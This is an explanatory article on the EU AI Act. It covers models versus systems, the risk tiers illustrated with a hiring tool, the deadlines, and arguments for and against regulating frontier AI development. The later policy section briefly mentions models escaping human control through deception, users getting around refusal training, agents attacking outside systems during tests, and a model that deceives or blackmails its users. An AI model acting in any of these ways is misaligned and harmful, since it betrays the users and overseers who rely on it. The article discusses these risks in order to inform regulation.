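# The EU AI Act: regulating AI by use or by how frontier models are developed

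## What a law on AI can attach to

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It applies to companies anywhere in the world that offer AI in the EU. The European Commission describes it in *AI Act*, its public summary of the law, as the first comprehensive legal framework on AI worldwide. Most of the Act's rules depend on what an AI product is for. It sets strict duties for software that sorts job applications and almost none for spam filters. One chapter instead places duties on the companies that make general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT series or Google's Gemini, no matter what customers later do with them.

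The Act therefore regulates both uses and models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, argues for a third approach, which is to regulate the company itself. A rule that attaches to the wrong thing may take effect too late, or apply to a firm that can do nothing about the risk.

Three institutions made the Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts and proposes laws. The European Parliament, which EU citizens elect, and the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, each adopt a position on the draft and then have to agree on a single text. They usually do this in a trilogue, a closed negotiation between their representatives in which the Commission also takes part. The trilogue meetings on the Act ran from June to December 2023, according to the European Parliament's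 *Artificial intelligence act*. Since then the Commission, through its AI Office, has also become the sole enforcer of the rules on general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most AI products.

### Models, systems and who answers for them

The EU AI Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A model is the component that training produces, and a system is a working product or service that contains one or more models. According to Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's binding articles, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. For example, ChatGPT is a system, and GPT-3.5 is the model that ran inside it in early 2023.

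Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, offer a more technical distinction. For today's neural networks, they define a model as trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) plus architecture (the structure that connects them). A system is the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. In a survey of academic papers and policy documents, they found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms. The Act itself does not define "AI model", although its 68 definitions (European Commission, *Article 3*) include "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model".

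The distinction between a model and the application built on it can determine who takes the blame. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. The court blamed the application rather than the underlying model, because components around the model had led it to produce the material. The distinction can also determine whether a remedy works. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT, partly because of the personal data used to train GPT-3.5. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures to the product, but the data may have remained in the model.

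The Act has no separate category for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision. According to the European Commission, an agent is typically a system that contains a general-purpose model.

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many different systems. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include the example of a model that can only transcribe speech, which does not qualify however much computing power was used to train it. Providers of the most capable models, classed as "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", have extra duties because those models' advanced capabilities could cause harm on a large scale.

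People in industry and research more often talk about "frontier models", a term the Act does not use. Bullock and colleagues (2024), in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, note that the two labels refer to similar models but are not synonymous. "Frontier" is also ambiguous. Toner and Fist, who summarised a series of expert workshops in 2023, distinguish models at the current cutting edge from models above a set level of danger. Models drop out of the first group as the field advances, while the second group only grows and eventually includes models far behind the best. The Act's special class is closer to the cutting-edge sense, because it depends on capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission does not take this to mean a fixed level.

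Duties then fall on companies and people according to their role. A provider develops a system or model, or has someone else develop it, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses a system in a professional capacity. A downstream provider builds a system on a model, often one that another company made. Suppose a software firm builds a CV-screening tool on an OpenAI model and sells the tool to a bank. OpenAI is the provider of the model, the software firm is a downstream provider and is responsible for the system, and the bank is the deployer. A job applicant has none of these roles, and neither does someone who chats with ChatGPT at home. A company can hold more than one role. OpenAI is the provider of both its models and ChatGPT, and has to meet the duties for each.

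### One model from training to use

Use-based regulation, meaning rules that attach to what people use a system for, has little to apply to while a developer is building a new frontier model. The developer plans its computing budget, runs some small experiments and then starts the large pre-training run, in which the model acquires its general abilities from a vast amount of data. Further training follows, for instance to specialise the model. All of this can happen before anyone decides to use the model to screen job applicants, for example.

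Development-based regulation attaches to how a model is trained, tested and secured, whatever its later use. For example, Toner and Fist describe a government register of large models, to which developers would report training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used in training), key facts about the training data, test results and security practices. In 2023 they considered this kind of reporting ready for legislation, but not mandatory safety tests, because experts had not agreed on which tests to run.

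The developer tests the model during and after training. It may check whether the model can help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) proposed that outsiders scrutinise these tests thoroughly and that the results inform whether and how the developer deploys the model.

Developers often use a model themselves before releasing it to customers, which is called internal deployment. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that uses a powerful model in-house to make money on the financial markets. A use-based law on trading could cover this. A law based only on the model's properties could miss part of the danger, since some of it may come from the staff, strategies and other models that the developer combines with the model.

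The next stage is release, which the Act calls "placing on the market". This means first making a model or system available in the EU in the course of business, whether as a download, a cloud service, a chatbot on a website or an API, which lets other companies' software use the model. Downstream providers then build the model into products, and deployers use those products.

Use-based rules can apply before anyone uses the product. The Act's duties for high-risk systems depend largely on the intended purpose, which is the use that the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A firm that markets its product as a tool for ranking job applicants therefore takes on those duties.

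Entity-based regulation attaches to the company that develops frontier models and can cover its conduct at all these stages. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour it partly because some dangers aren't tied to a particular model or use. A developer might guard a powerful algorithm so poorly that a foreign adversary steals it, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare drug makers, whose medicines US law regulates mainly product by product, with banks. A drug that has left the factory rarely becomes riskier through anything the company does afterwards, but a failure in a bank's processes can suddenly make a safe financial product dangerous, so regulators supervise the bank. A company that runs its model on its own computers and keeps changing it does resemble a bank. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download is more like a drug maker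 in this respect, because its later conduct is unlikely to make the released model riskier.

### Trigger and reach

A law's trigger is the event that makes it apply, and its reach is the range of activities it then covers, whether they happen before or after that event. For example, a law on restaurants might apply only once a restaurant opens but still contain rules about how the owner builds the kitchen.

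Ball and Ramakrishnan also distinguish a statute's trigger, which determines whom it covers, from its substance, the duties it imposes. They show that lawmakers can freely combine different kinds of trigger and substance. Their sample trigger for an entity-based law is spending more than $1 billion in a year on developing advanced AI. In a hybrid they describe, training a single model with 10^26 operations would bring a developer under the law, and the duties would then extend to the whole company, including its governance and its protection against insider threats.

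In the AI Act the usual trigger is release, but the reach is much longer. The main cases look like this:

| Duties | Trigger | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements for high-risk systems | The provider places the system on the market or puts it into service | Back to training data and testing, and forward to monitoring after sale |
| Documentation, copyright policy and public summary of training content for general-purpose models | The provider places the model on the EU market | Back to the training process and its data, and forward through later changes to the model |
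| Notice to the Commission that a model falls in the systemic-risk class | Training compute passes a legal threshold, or the provider learns that it will | May fall due before training ends |
| Assessment and reduction of systemic risks | The model meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class | From the start of the large pre-training run and throughout the model's life |

"Putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use, so a bank that builds a hiring tool for its own personnel department can fall under the Act without selling anything. The term applies only to systems. For models, the Commission reaches a partly similar result by treating internal use as placing on the market if the internal process is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. Recital 97 excludes other purely internal use from the model duties. But under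 the same recital, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", so it is open to argument whether those duties apply to a frontier model used only inside the company that developed it.

Developers may have to notify the Commission before the model exists. They allocate computing power before a large pre-training run begins, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total at that point. If the estimate passes the threshold, they have two weeks to report it.

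This is in tension with Article 2 of the EU AI Act, which excludes research, testing and development before release, apart from testing in real-world conditions. Under Recital 97, the model duties likewise apply once the provider places the model on the market. One reading that reconciles the texts is that a developer owes little or nothing for a model it never releases, but if it does release one, it must show that it managed the risks from the start of training. That reading works reasonably well for documentation and risk assessment, but less well for a notice due months before release. The Commission's guidelines set out how it intends to enforce the Act, but they do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

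### Why "risk-based" does not mean "use-based"

EU officials usually describe the Act as risk-based, which means, in the words of the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, "the higher the risk to cause harm to society, the stricter the rules". A use-based law attaches duties to the uses of AI. The Commission's original proposal was both risk-based and use-based, because it sorted AI systems into tiers of risk mainly by their use. This may be why people treat the two terms as interchangeable.

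A law about models can be risk-based too, as the Act's chapter on general-purpose models shows. The basic duties concern documentation, copyright and a public summary of training content, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate those models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from its research service, describes the Act as regulating systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. For the models, however, capability is largely a proxy for risk. A use-based law also doesn't have to be risk-based. A rule requiring the same label on every AI-written text, whether a horoscope or a medical leaflet, would regulate a use without regard to its risk.

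### When the duties start

The timetable has changed since 2024. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) records. It postponed the high-risk duties, in part because the technical standards that would help companies comply were late. The duties on general-purpose models kept their original dates, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out. Together with the Council's dates for the legislation and the high-risk rules, they give the following outline:

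- **21 April 2021:** the Commission proposes the Act.
- **9 December 2023:** negotiators for the Council and Parliament reach a political deal.
- **1 August 2024:** the Act enters into force, with most duties still to come.
- **2 August 2025:** duties begin for providers of general-purpose models. Providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027.
- **2 August 2026:** the Commission gains the power to enforce those duties, including through fines.
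- **2 December 2027:** duties begin for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as CV-screening tools.
- **2 August 2028:** duties begin for high-risk systems inside regulated products, such as toys and lifts.

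## A CV-screening tool under the Act's risk tiers

Suppose a software firm in Lyon sells a tool that helps employers choose whom to interview. The tool compares each CV with the job description and gives the applicant a score out of 100. Recruiters see a ranked list, which they can overrule. The firm trained the underlying model itself, so no model supplier shares its duties.

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems into four tiers. Article 5 bans some practices outright, such as social scoring. High-risk systems are legal, but only if their providers and deployers meet a long list of duties. The third tier carries disclosure duties, so a company that offers a chatbot has to make sure people know they are talking to a machine. Everything else, including spam filters, counts as minimal risk, and companies have almost no duties under the Act for these systems beyond making some effort to teach their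 staff about AI. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) counts only three tiers, because legal scholars dispute that the disclosure duties mark a separate level of risk. Those duties can also apply to a high-risk system, such as a chatbot that interviews and scores applicants.

### Finding the tier

The Act applies only if the tool is an AI system, which roughly means software that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. A model that learned to score CVs from past applications meets this definition. Recital 12 excludes software that only carries out rules people have defined, such as a script that discards every CV without a nursing licence number, even if the script rejects just as many people as the model.

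The European Commission counts nine banned practices in Article 5, and two of them come close to recruitment. One is social scoring, which means rating people over time on their social behaviour or personal traits, when the score leads to bad treatment that is either in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did. A city would break this ban if it scored residents on their parking fines and online quarrels, then moved low scorers down the queue for childcare. The Lyon tool also scores people, but on their qualifications and experience, and for the job they applied for.

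The other is emotion recognition in the workplace, which the Commission takes to cover job candidates as well as staff. The firm could not legally add a feature that read nervousness from applicants' faces during video interviews. A feature that judged an applicant's mood from the wording of a cover letter would probably fall outside the ban, which covers only inferences from biometric data. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classifies the rhythm of someone's typing as biometric data, but not the text they type.

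A high-risk system can look much like a banned one. The European Commission's draft guidelines include a background-check system that combines an applicant's job history, credit data and social media activity into a "low", "medium" or "high risk" label. The Commission lists this system as high-risk, and therefore allowed as long as other laws permit the use of the data, even though it looks rather like social scoring, which is banned.

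The Lyon tool is high-risk under Annex III, which gives a closed list of uses in each of eight areas, including education, policing, migration and employment. Point 4(a) covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. A second route into the high-risk tier covers AI in regulated products such as lifts, so it does not apply to a hiring tool.

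Annex III classifies systems by their intended purpose, so the firm's own description of its product determines whether it is high-risk. The firm has to work this out before it sells the first copy. Leaving the final decision to recruiters does not take the tool out of the high-risk tier. The Commission considers that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, and its example of a high-risk tool is one whose users "retain discretion to review, override, or supplement" the rankings.

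The firm could also sell the same matching model to jobseekers, who would upload a CV and receive a ranked list of vacancies. This product falls outside Annex III, even though the calculation may be identical, because the candidate controls it and no employer sees the result. The European Commission again treats such a system as high-risk if an employment agency's caseworkers use it to decide which candidates to send to which employers.

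Different pieces of recruitment software can therefore end up in very different tiers:

| Software | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reads emotions from faces in job interviews | Prohibited | Article 5 bans emotion recognition at work, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Ranks applicants for a recruiter | High-risk | It evaluates candidates on an employer's behalf |
| Checks a lawyer's bar membership | Exempt from the high-risk tier | It confirms a fact and makes no judgement |
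| Chats with applicants about the company's benefits | Disclosure duty | It has no role in selection, but people may take it for a human |
| Ranks vacancies for a jobseeker | Outside the high-risk list | The candidate controls it |
| Removes spam from a recruiter's inbox | Minimal risk | Its purpose is not recruitment |

The spam filter can also keep someone from getting a job. If it deletes an application, the applicant is no better off than someone the ranking tool put last. The Act treats the two differently because filtering email rarely has this effect, while the ranking tool's purpose is to decide who gets an interview.

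### The exception for minor tasks

Article 6(3) exempts some systems on the Annex III list from the high-risk tier, an exception that was not in the Commission's 2021 proposal. Under the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a system needs to meet only one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing the human judgement, or does preparatory work for an assessment. Software that schedules interviews qualifies, as does software that audits anonymised records of past hiring for signs of bias.

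The Lyon tool meets none of these conditions, since a score is already a judgement about the applicant. Meeting one would not exempt it, because it profiles people, and an Annex III system that does this is always high-risk. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict how well they will perform at work.

Small changes to a product can decide whether the exception applies. A program that writes a job description from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications is exempt. If the program itself works out which qualifications the job needs, the European Commission considers it high-risk, because those requirements affect who can get the job. The Lyon firm could not avoid the high-risk tier by splitting its tool into a CV reader, a matching module and a sorting module, because the Commission would assess them together if their joint output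 influences the hiring decision.

Providers judge for themselves whether they qualify for the exception. They must document their reasoning before launch and register the system in an EU database. The Commission wanted to drop the registration duty in the 2026 amendments, but the Council of the EU and Parliament reinstated it. Without the register, an authority would have no easy way to find out who had used the exception. Authorities can demand the documentation, and they can fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the high-risk duties.

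### Duties of the provider and the employer

Articles 9 to 15 contain the main requirements for the tool itself. Under Article 9, the firm must look for foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and reduce them, and must keep doing so throughout the product's life. The firm might find that the tool gives low scores to people with career breaks, which puts many mothers at a disadvantage.

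Article 10 requires the firm to examine its datasets for bias and make sure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative. If the firm trained its model on the past decisions of companies that mostly hired men, for example, the model may have learned to prefer men. To check for discrimination, the firm may need data on applicants' ethnic origin or disabilities, which data protection law normally makes hard to use. The Act allows the firm to use such data where strictly necessary, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended this permission to deployers.

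Articles 11 and 12 require technical documentation and automatic logs, so that an authority can later reconstruct what happened. Article 13 requires instructions that tell employers how accurate the tool is and where it performs badly. Article 14 requires the firm to design the tool so that a recruiter can understand its output, avoid accepting it uncritically, and overrule it. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but gives no figures.

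Before selling the tool, the firm must carry out its own conformity assessment, a formal check that the product meets these requirements. According to the recitals of the amending regulation, outside assessment bodies currently have a role only for the biometric systems in Annex III, such as facial recognition. The firm then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark, and registers the tool. National authorities can investigate it afterwards. A company that breaches the high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms, the maximum is the lower of the two.

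The employer, as the deployer, has fewer duties than the provider. It must follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell the provider and the authorities if it finds a serious problem. It must also tell applicants that it is using the tool on them, and a rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of the tool's role in the decision. Most private employers need not carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, which the Act mainly requires of public bodies, companies providing public services, and banks and insurers that assess individuals.

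The employer knows much less about the tool than the firm that sells it, so it makes sense to give the firm most of the compliance work. But the applicant's protection then depends largely on the firm's own assessment, and the firm has an interest in finding that its tool works well. The documentation duties help only if national authorities have the staff to read what companies write.

### Why the Commission regulated uses

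The Commission's original proposal for the Act, in April 2021, already listed hiring software as high-risk. Much of the Act's structure comes from older EU product-safety law. For decades the EU has set broad safety requirements for products such as toys and lifts, left the technical details to standards bodies, and let manufacturers sell conforming products across the single market. The Act takes concepts such as "placing on the market", conformity assessment and intended purpose from this tradition. These concepts suit physical products fairly well, because a manufacturer usually knows what its product is for.

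The Commission also wanted a law that would not need amending each time developers changed their methods. Point 4(a) does not mention any particular technique, so it applies equally to a simple statistical model from 2021 and a large language model from 2026.

Regulating only listed uses also kept compliance costs down. In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission compared several options, including a voluntary label, separate laws for each sector and mandatory requirements for all AI. It preferred mandatory requirements for high-risk systems and voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. It estimated that compliance would cost roughly €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that verification would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. A rule covering all AI would have imposed similar costs on the makers of spam filters, with little benefit.

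This argument depends on high-risk systems being a small minority. The Commission's impact assessment put them at 5% to 15% of AI applications, but that was an assumption made to calculate costs. In 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, tried to classify 106 AI systems from company departments such as human resources, marketing and accounting. It put 18% in the high-risk tier and 42% in lower tiers, and could not classify the remaining 40%. The high-risk share of its sample could therefore have been from 18% to 58%, above the Commission's range.

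Both figures are early estimates. appliedAI did not draw a random sample of AI systems in Europe, and it worked from a draft of the law, before the Article 6(3) exception took its final form. That exception should lower the high-risk share. The Commission's 2026 draft guidelines also resolve some questions about employment, one of the areas where appliedAI found the classification unclear. The 40% figure is probably more important, because a firm that cannot tell which tier its system is in may pay for lawyers even if the system turns out to be minimal risk.

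### Fixed tiers or measured risk

The Act defines risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, but Gasiola and colleagues point out that lawmakers fixed the tiers in advance from an abstract assessment. They found no method for calculating risk in the 2021 impact assessment or the Commission's later guidelines. As a result, a tool that ranks 20 applicants for a summer job is in the same tier as one that ranks 200,000 applicants a year for a supermarket chain.

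*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) makes a related complaint. It cites the legal scholar Ebers, who considers the tiers rigid and objects that providers largely certify themselves, and Wachter, who attributes the breadth of the Article 6(3) exceptions to industry lobbying. Levy and Perl model their proposal on aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing per hour of operation. An authority would set an acceptable failure rate for each AI system. A statistical test would then make many small random changes to the system's inputs and calculate an upper limit on how often it fails.

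They demonstrate the idea on an automatic braking system, where it is fairly clear what a failure is. Failure is harder to define in hiring. A tester can change the name or postcode on a CV and see whether the score moves, which would be a valuable check for discrimination. But nobody knows the correct ranking of 200 applicants, so there is no failure rate for the ranking as a whole. Measurement could make Article 15 much more precise for some systems, but lawmakers would still have to decide whether to regulate hiring at all, which depends on how much they think a fair chance at a job matters.

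The main argument for fixed lists is legal certainty. In October 2020 the EU's national leaders asked the Commission for "a clear, objective definition" of high-risk AI, according to the Council of the EU. A small firm can read Annex III and see that it covers CV ranking, without estimating the probability of discrimination. A fixed list is also harder to manipulate. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking" if companies choose how to calculate the risk, because each would have a reason to choose a method that puts its product in a lower tier. Their warning also applies to the Article 6(3) exception, where providers already make the assessment.

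The Commission reviews the list of high-risk uses every year and can add one without a new law if the use poses at least as much risk as those already listed. The new use must also fall within one of the list's eight existing areas. Adding a harmful use outside those areas would require an ordinary amendment to the Act, which can take years.

The list has so far provided less certainty than its supporters promised. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026. The Commission published only a draft, on 19 May, and the part on Annex III alone runs to nearly 150 pages. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), an article by the compliance software company Secure Privacy, the Commission has promised the final version by the end of the year. The uncertainty mostly concerns borderline products, such as the program that writes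 job descriptions. The classification of a tool as typical as the one from Lyon was never in doubt, and a fixed list still seems the better starting point for hiring.

### The delay to the high-risk duties

The Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for hiring tools from August 2026 to December 2027. The European Parliament and Council cited late standards and delays in setting up the national authorities and assessment bodies that would apply the rules.

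Standards matter because the Act's requirements are general. A provider has to use "sufficiently representative" data, for example, and a standard can set out how to check this. A company that follows a harmonised standard is also presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. According to the European Parliament's research service, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others are still in development.

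Companies had also lobbied for more time. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and ASML, signed an open letter asking for a two-year pause. The Commission first ruled out a delay, then proposed one that November. It is hard to know how much the letter contributed, because the late standards already gave the Commission a reason to propose a delay.

The Commission's proposal would have started the duties once standards and other support were ready, with December 2027 as the latest date for hiring tools. Parliament and the Council chose a fixed date instead. A fixed date lets companies plan, but the duties could still begin before the standards are finished, which the delay was meant to prevent.

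More than a hundred civil-society organisations opposed the wider package of changes to EU digital law, which they described as a rollback of fundamental rights. For job applicants, the most direct objection is that they have to wait another 16 months for the new protections. Equality and data protection law already apply to hiring software, but a rejected applicant who suspects discrimination has trouble proving it without the logs, bias checks and explanations that the Act would require.

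The delay weakens the Act more than 16 months suggests because of how the Act treats older products. A high-risk system that is on the market before the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. The amending regulation clarifies that this exemption covers every later copy of the same type and model. If the Lyon firm launches its tool in November 2027, it can keep selling an unchanged version for years without meeting Articles 9 to 15, whereas if it launches in January 2028, it must comply from the first sale. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but private employers' tools have no such deadline.

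Some delay was reasonable because small firms in particular would have struggled to show compliance before the technical standards were ready. The late standards do not justify letting a hiring tool launched during the delay keep its exemption indefinitely. Lawmakers could have postponed the duties and still set a final compliance date for private employers' tools, as they did for public authorities' tools.

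### A chatbot that nobody sold as a hiring tool

The design works less well for software with no particular purpose. A recruiter can paste 50 CVs into a general chatbot and ask for the best five. The chatbot then does similar work to the Lyon tool and exposes applicants to a similar risk of discrimination. But if its provider never offered it for recruitment, recruitment is not part of its intended purpose, and the European Commission accepts that a system without a listed purpose cannot be high-risk under Annex III.

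The draft guidelines try to limit this gap. If a provider presents its chatbot as useful for almost everything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose. Excluding hiring in the terms of service is not enough if the company's advertisements show recruiters sorting CVs with the chatbot. This reading is sensible, but a provider can avoid it fairly easily by clearly excluding hiring in all its materials, even though the chatbot can still rank CVs.

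Responsibility may then pass to the employer. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on a provider's duties. The Commission is still preparing guidelines on that article, and it is unclear whether pasting CVs into a chat window changes a system's purpose. If it does, the employer would have to document and test a system whose training data it has never seen. The chatbot's developer, which knows the data, would have no high-risk duties, although the drafters later gave developers of general-purpose models some separate ones. An authority would also struggle to find such a case, because the chatbot is not registered in the EU database as a hiring tool and applicants may never learn that the recruiter used it.

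## The case for regulating frontier development, and the case against

When a recruiter ranks CVs with a general chatbot, the harm is easy to locate because an employer turns down an applicant, who can complain. Frontier models could cause harm that is much harder to trace to a particular use. A model might break into a computer network while its developer is still testing it, or a thief might copy a model that the developer never meant to release. Supporters of development-based regulation conclude that the law has to apply while a company is building the model. Critics reply that a model does harm only when someone uses it, and that rules on development would mainly protect the largest companies.

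During the negotiations on the EU AI Act, European governments argued about whether to regulate frontier development, but the arguments of principle come mostly from researchers, investors and AI companies.

### Rules before release

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 white paper, made an early and influential case for regulating development. Its 24 authors included academics, think-tank researchers and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper defines frontier models as highly capable general models that could have dangerous capabilities, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or escaping human control through deception. This definition requires only that danger be possible, so many of the paper's proposed duties would apply before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous.

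The white paper's argument rests on three problems. One is that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. The Lyon firm knows what its CV-screening tool does because it built the tool for that purpose, but the developer of a large language model typically starts by training it to predict text and finds out afterwards what else it can do. If the developer doesn't run the right test, it may unknowingly release a dangerous model.

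Another problem is that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse once a model is in wide use. They can train a model to refuse certain requests, but users keep finding ways around this. The last problem is that capabilities spread. A trained model is a file of numbers, so anyone who steals or downloads it can copy it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

These problems require different duties. Testing helps with unexpected capabilities, and monitoring after release helps with misuse. Neither does much to prevent theft of the model, so the developer also needs good security from the moment the model exists. The white paper therefore proposes involving regulators during development, at release and afterwards.

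It proposes three building blocks:

- **Standards:** a process in which government, industry and others write safety standards for frontier developers and update them quickly.
- **Visibility:** registration and reporting duties, along with protection for whistleblowers, so that regulators know what developers are building.
- **Compliance:** some means of making developers follow the standards.

The white paper leaves fairly open how to ensure compliance. It describes self-regulation, such as voluntary certification, as a useful first step that is unlikely to be enough. A government could instead give an authority the power to punish developers that break the rules, or require a licence to release a frontier model and perhaps even to develop one. The paper discusses licensing as an option and warns against both overregulation and moving too slowly.

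A licence is much stricter than a penalty, because a developer needs permission before it starts, instead of answering for any breach later. An application for a licence to develop a model would also be hard to assess, because the developer would have to show that the model is safe before it exists. Officials would largely be judging the company, since they could examine only its plans, security and record.

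The 2023 paper argued for preparing early. It said that the models then in use did not yet seem to pose severe risks to public safety, and it described its own definition of frontier models as too imprecise for a law. As a starting point, it suggested covering models trained with a very large amount of computing power.

The white paper also excludes narrow models, even dangerous ones. It describes researchers who set a drug-discovery system to search for toxic molecules and got more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Because the harm in such cases is intended or at least foreseeable, the authors think targeted rules may suit these models better. This is a partial concession to supporters of use-based regulation, because a rule about a model's purpose may be enough when everyone knows what that purpose is.

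### Regulating what people do with AI

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the machine-learning teaching and research group fast.ai, replied to the white paper the same month in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen. Nobody can build a computer that is incapable of sending a blackmail threat, and Howard argues that developers likewise can't guarantee that a general model is safe. A law that demanded such a guarantee would force developers to keep the model to themselves and sell access to a restricted service such as ChatGPT.

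The companies' own staff would still have the unrestricted model. If AI becomes as powerful as the white paper warns, a few companies could then become more powerful than any state. Everyone else would have a strong motive to steal a model or train their own, which Howard thought would cost about $100 million. Volunteers might pool their gaming computers over the internet to train one. Governments could only prevent this by monitoring privately owned computer chips, which Howard considers worse than the problem.

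Howard would regulate high-risk applications, as the Commission originally proposed for the EU AI Act. He would also require companies to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and have society protect the infrastructure itself. For example, if criminals could use a benchtop DNA printer to make a pathogen, the government should secure the printers. That would be a lot of work, but less than controlling the world's computers.

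Perault (2025) makes a more conventional legal argument in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*. Matt Perault works for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and would benefit if they avoided costly rules. He points out that the law punishes someone who attacks a person with a hammer but has no special rules for how manufacturers make hammers. Laws against fraud, discrimination and unfair trade practices contain no exception for AI. Prosecutors may need more training and money to enforce them, but a rule about how engineers train models would not help a victim of fraud. It would also burden start-ups more than large companies, which can afford dozens of lawyers.

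Perault's financial interest is a reason to check the argument, but it does not make the argument wrong. The other side had interests too. Howard noted that many of the white paper's authors had links to OpenAI and Google.

The use-based approach works well when a harm has an identifiable victim, an identifiable perpetrator and a law against it. If a criminal clones a woman's voice and persuades her father to send money, it matters little which model the criminal used. An employer that rejects applicants because of their age breaks equality law whether or not it uses software. Such rules also tend to last, because they do not depend on how developers train their models.

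However, Howard and Perault have different laws in mind. Perault relies mainly on existing law, which mostly punishes people after they cause harm. Howard also supports duties that apply before the first sale, like those for the Lyon tool. The hiring case favours Howard's approach, because a rejected applicant needs the records that such duties create.

### Harm before any sale, and harm without a responsible user

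Howard argues that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. This is true of a model stored on a disk, but developers now train and test models as agents, which run programs and use other software. If an agent attacks an outside computer during a test, it does damage before the developer has any customers. A use-based law could cover the test by counting it as a use, but the law would then have to regulate what happens inside the developer's laboratory, which Howard wanted to avoid.

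A theft also causes harm without the developer or its customers using the model. The thief is to blame, but if the thief works for a foreign intelligence service, courts are unlikely to do much about it. Only the developer could have prevented the theft.

Some harms arise through the use of AI even though no user could reasonably be held responsible for them. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a model that deceives or blackmails the people who use it. It would have acquired this tendency in training, and its users could rarely detect it. A rule aimed at users would place duties on the victims. The same problem arises, less dramatically, if hundreds of millions of people rely on a system with a hidden flaw. Even if each of them uses it carefully and lawfully, the combined damage could be enormous.

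Punishment after the event also works badly for the worst harms. Someone who wants to start a pandemic is unlikely to worry about a lawsuit, and no company could pay for the damage.

Perault's hammer is therefore a poor comparison for a frontier model. A person with a hammer can see what it does and controls every blow. Governments do regulate the manufacture of products whose users cannot check them, such as aircraft and medicines. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, drew this comparison in June 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted frontier models to be rigorously tested, as cars, aeroplanes and drugs are, and unsafe releases to be stopped or reversed. But experts know much less about how to test an AI model than aviation regulators know about how aircraft fail. The comparison with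 aircraft and medicines supports giving a regulator authority over development, but it gives little guidance on what the regulator should require.

Howard's worry about concentrated power deserves more weight than the claim that development is harmless. Frontier development has become concentrated even without a licensing regime. By 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan counted only five to ten US companies at the frontier and estimated that a frontier system cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Gamers pooling their computers did not become serious competitors. Licences may therefore not be the main cause of concentration, but they could make it permanent, and the board issuing them would itself be extremely powerful.

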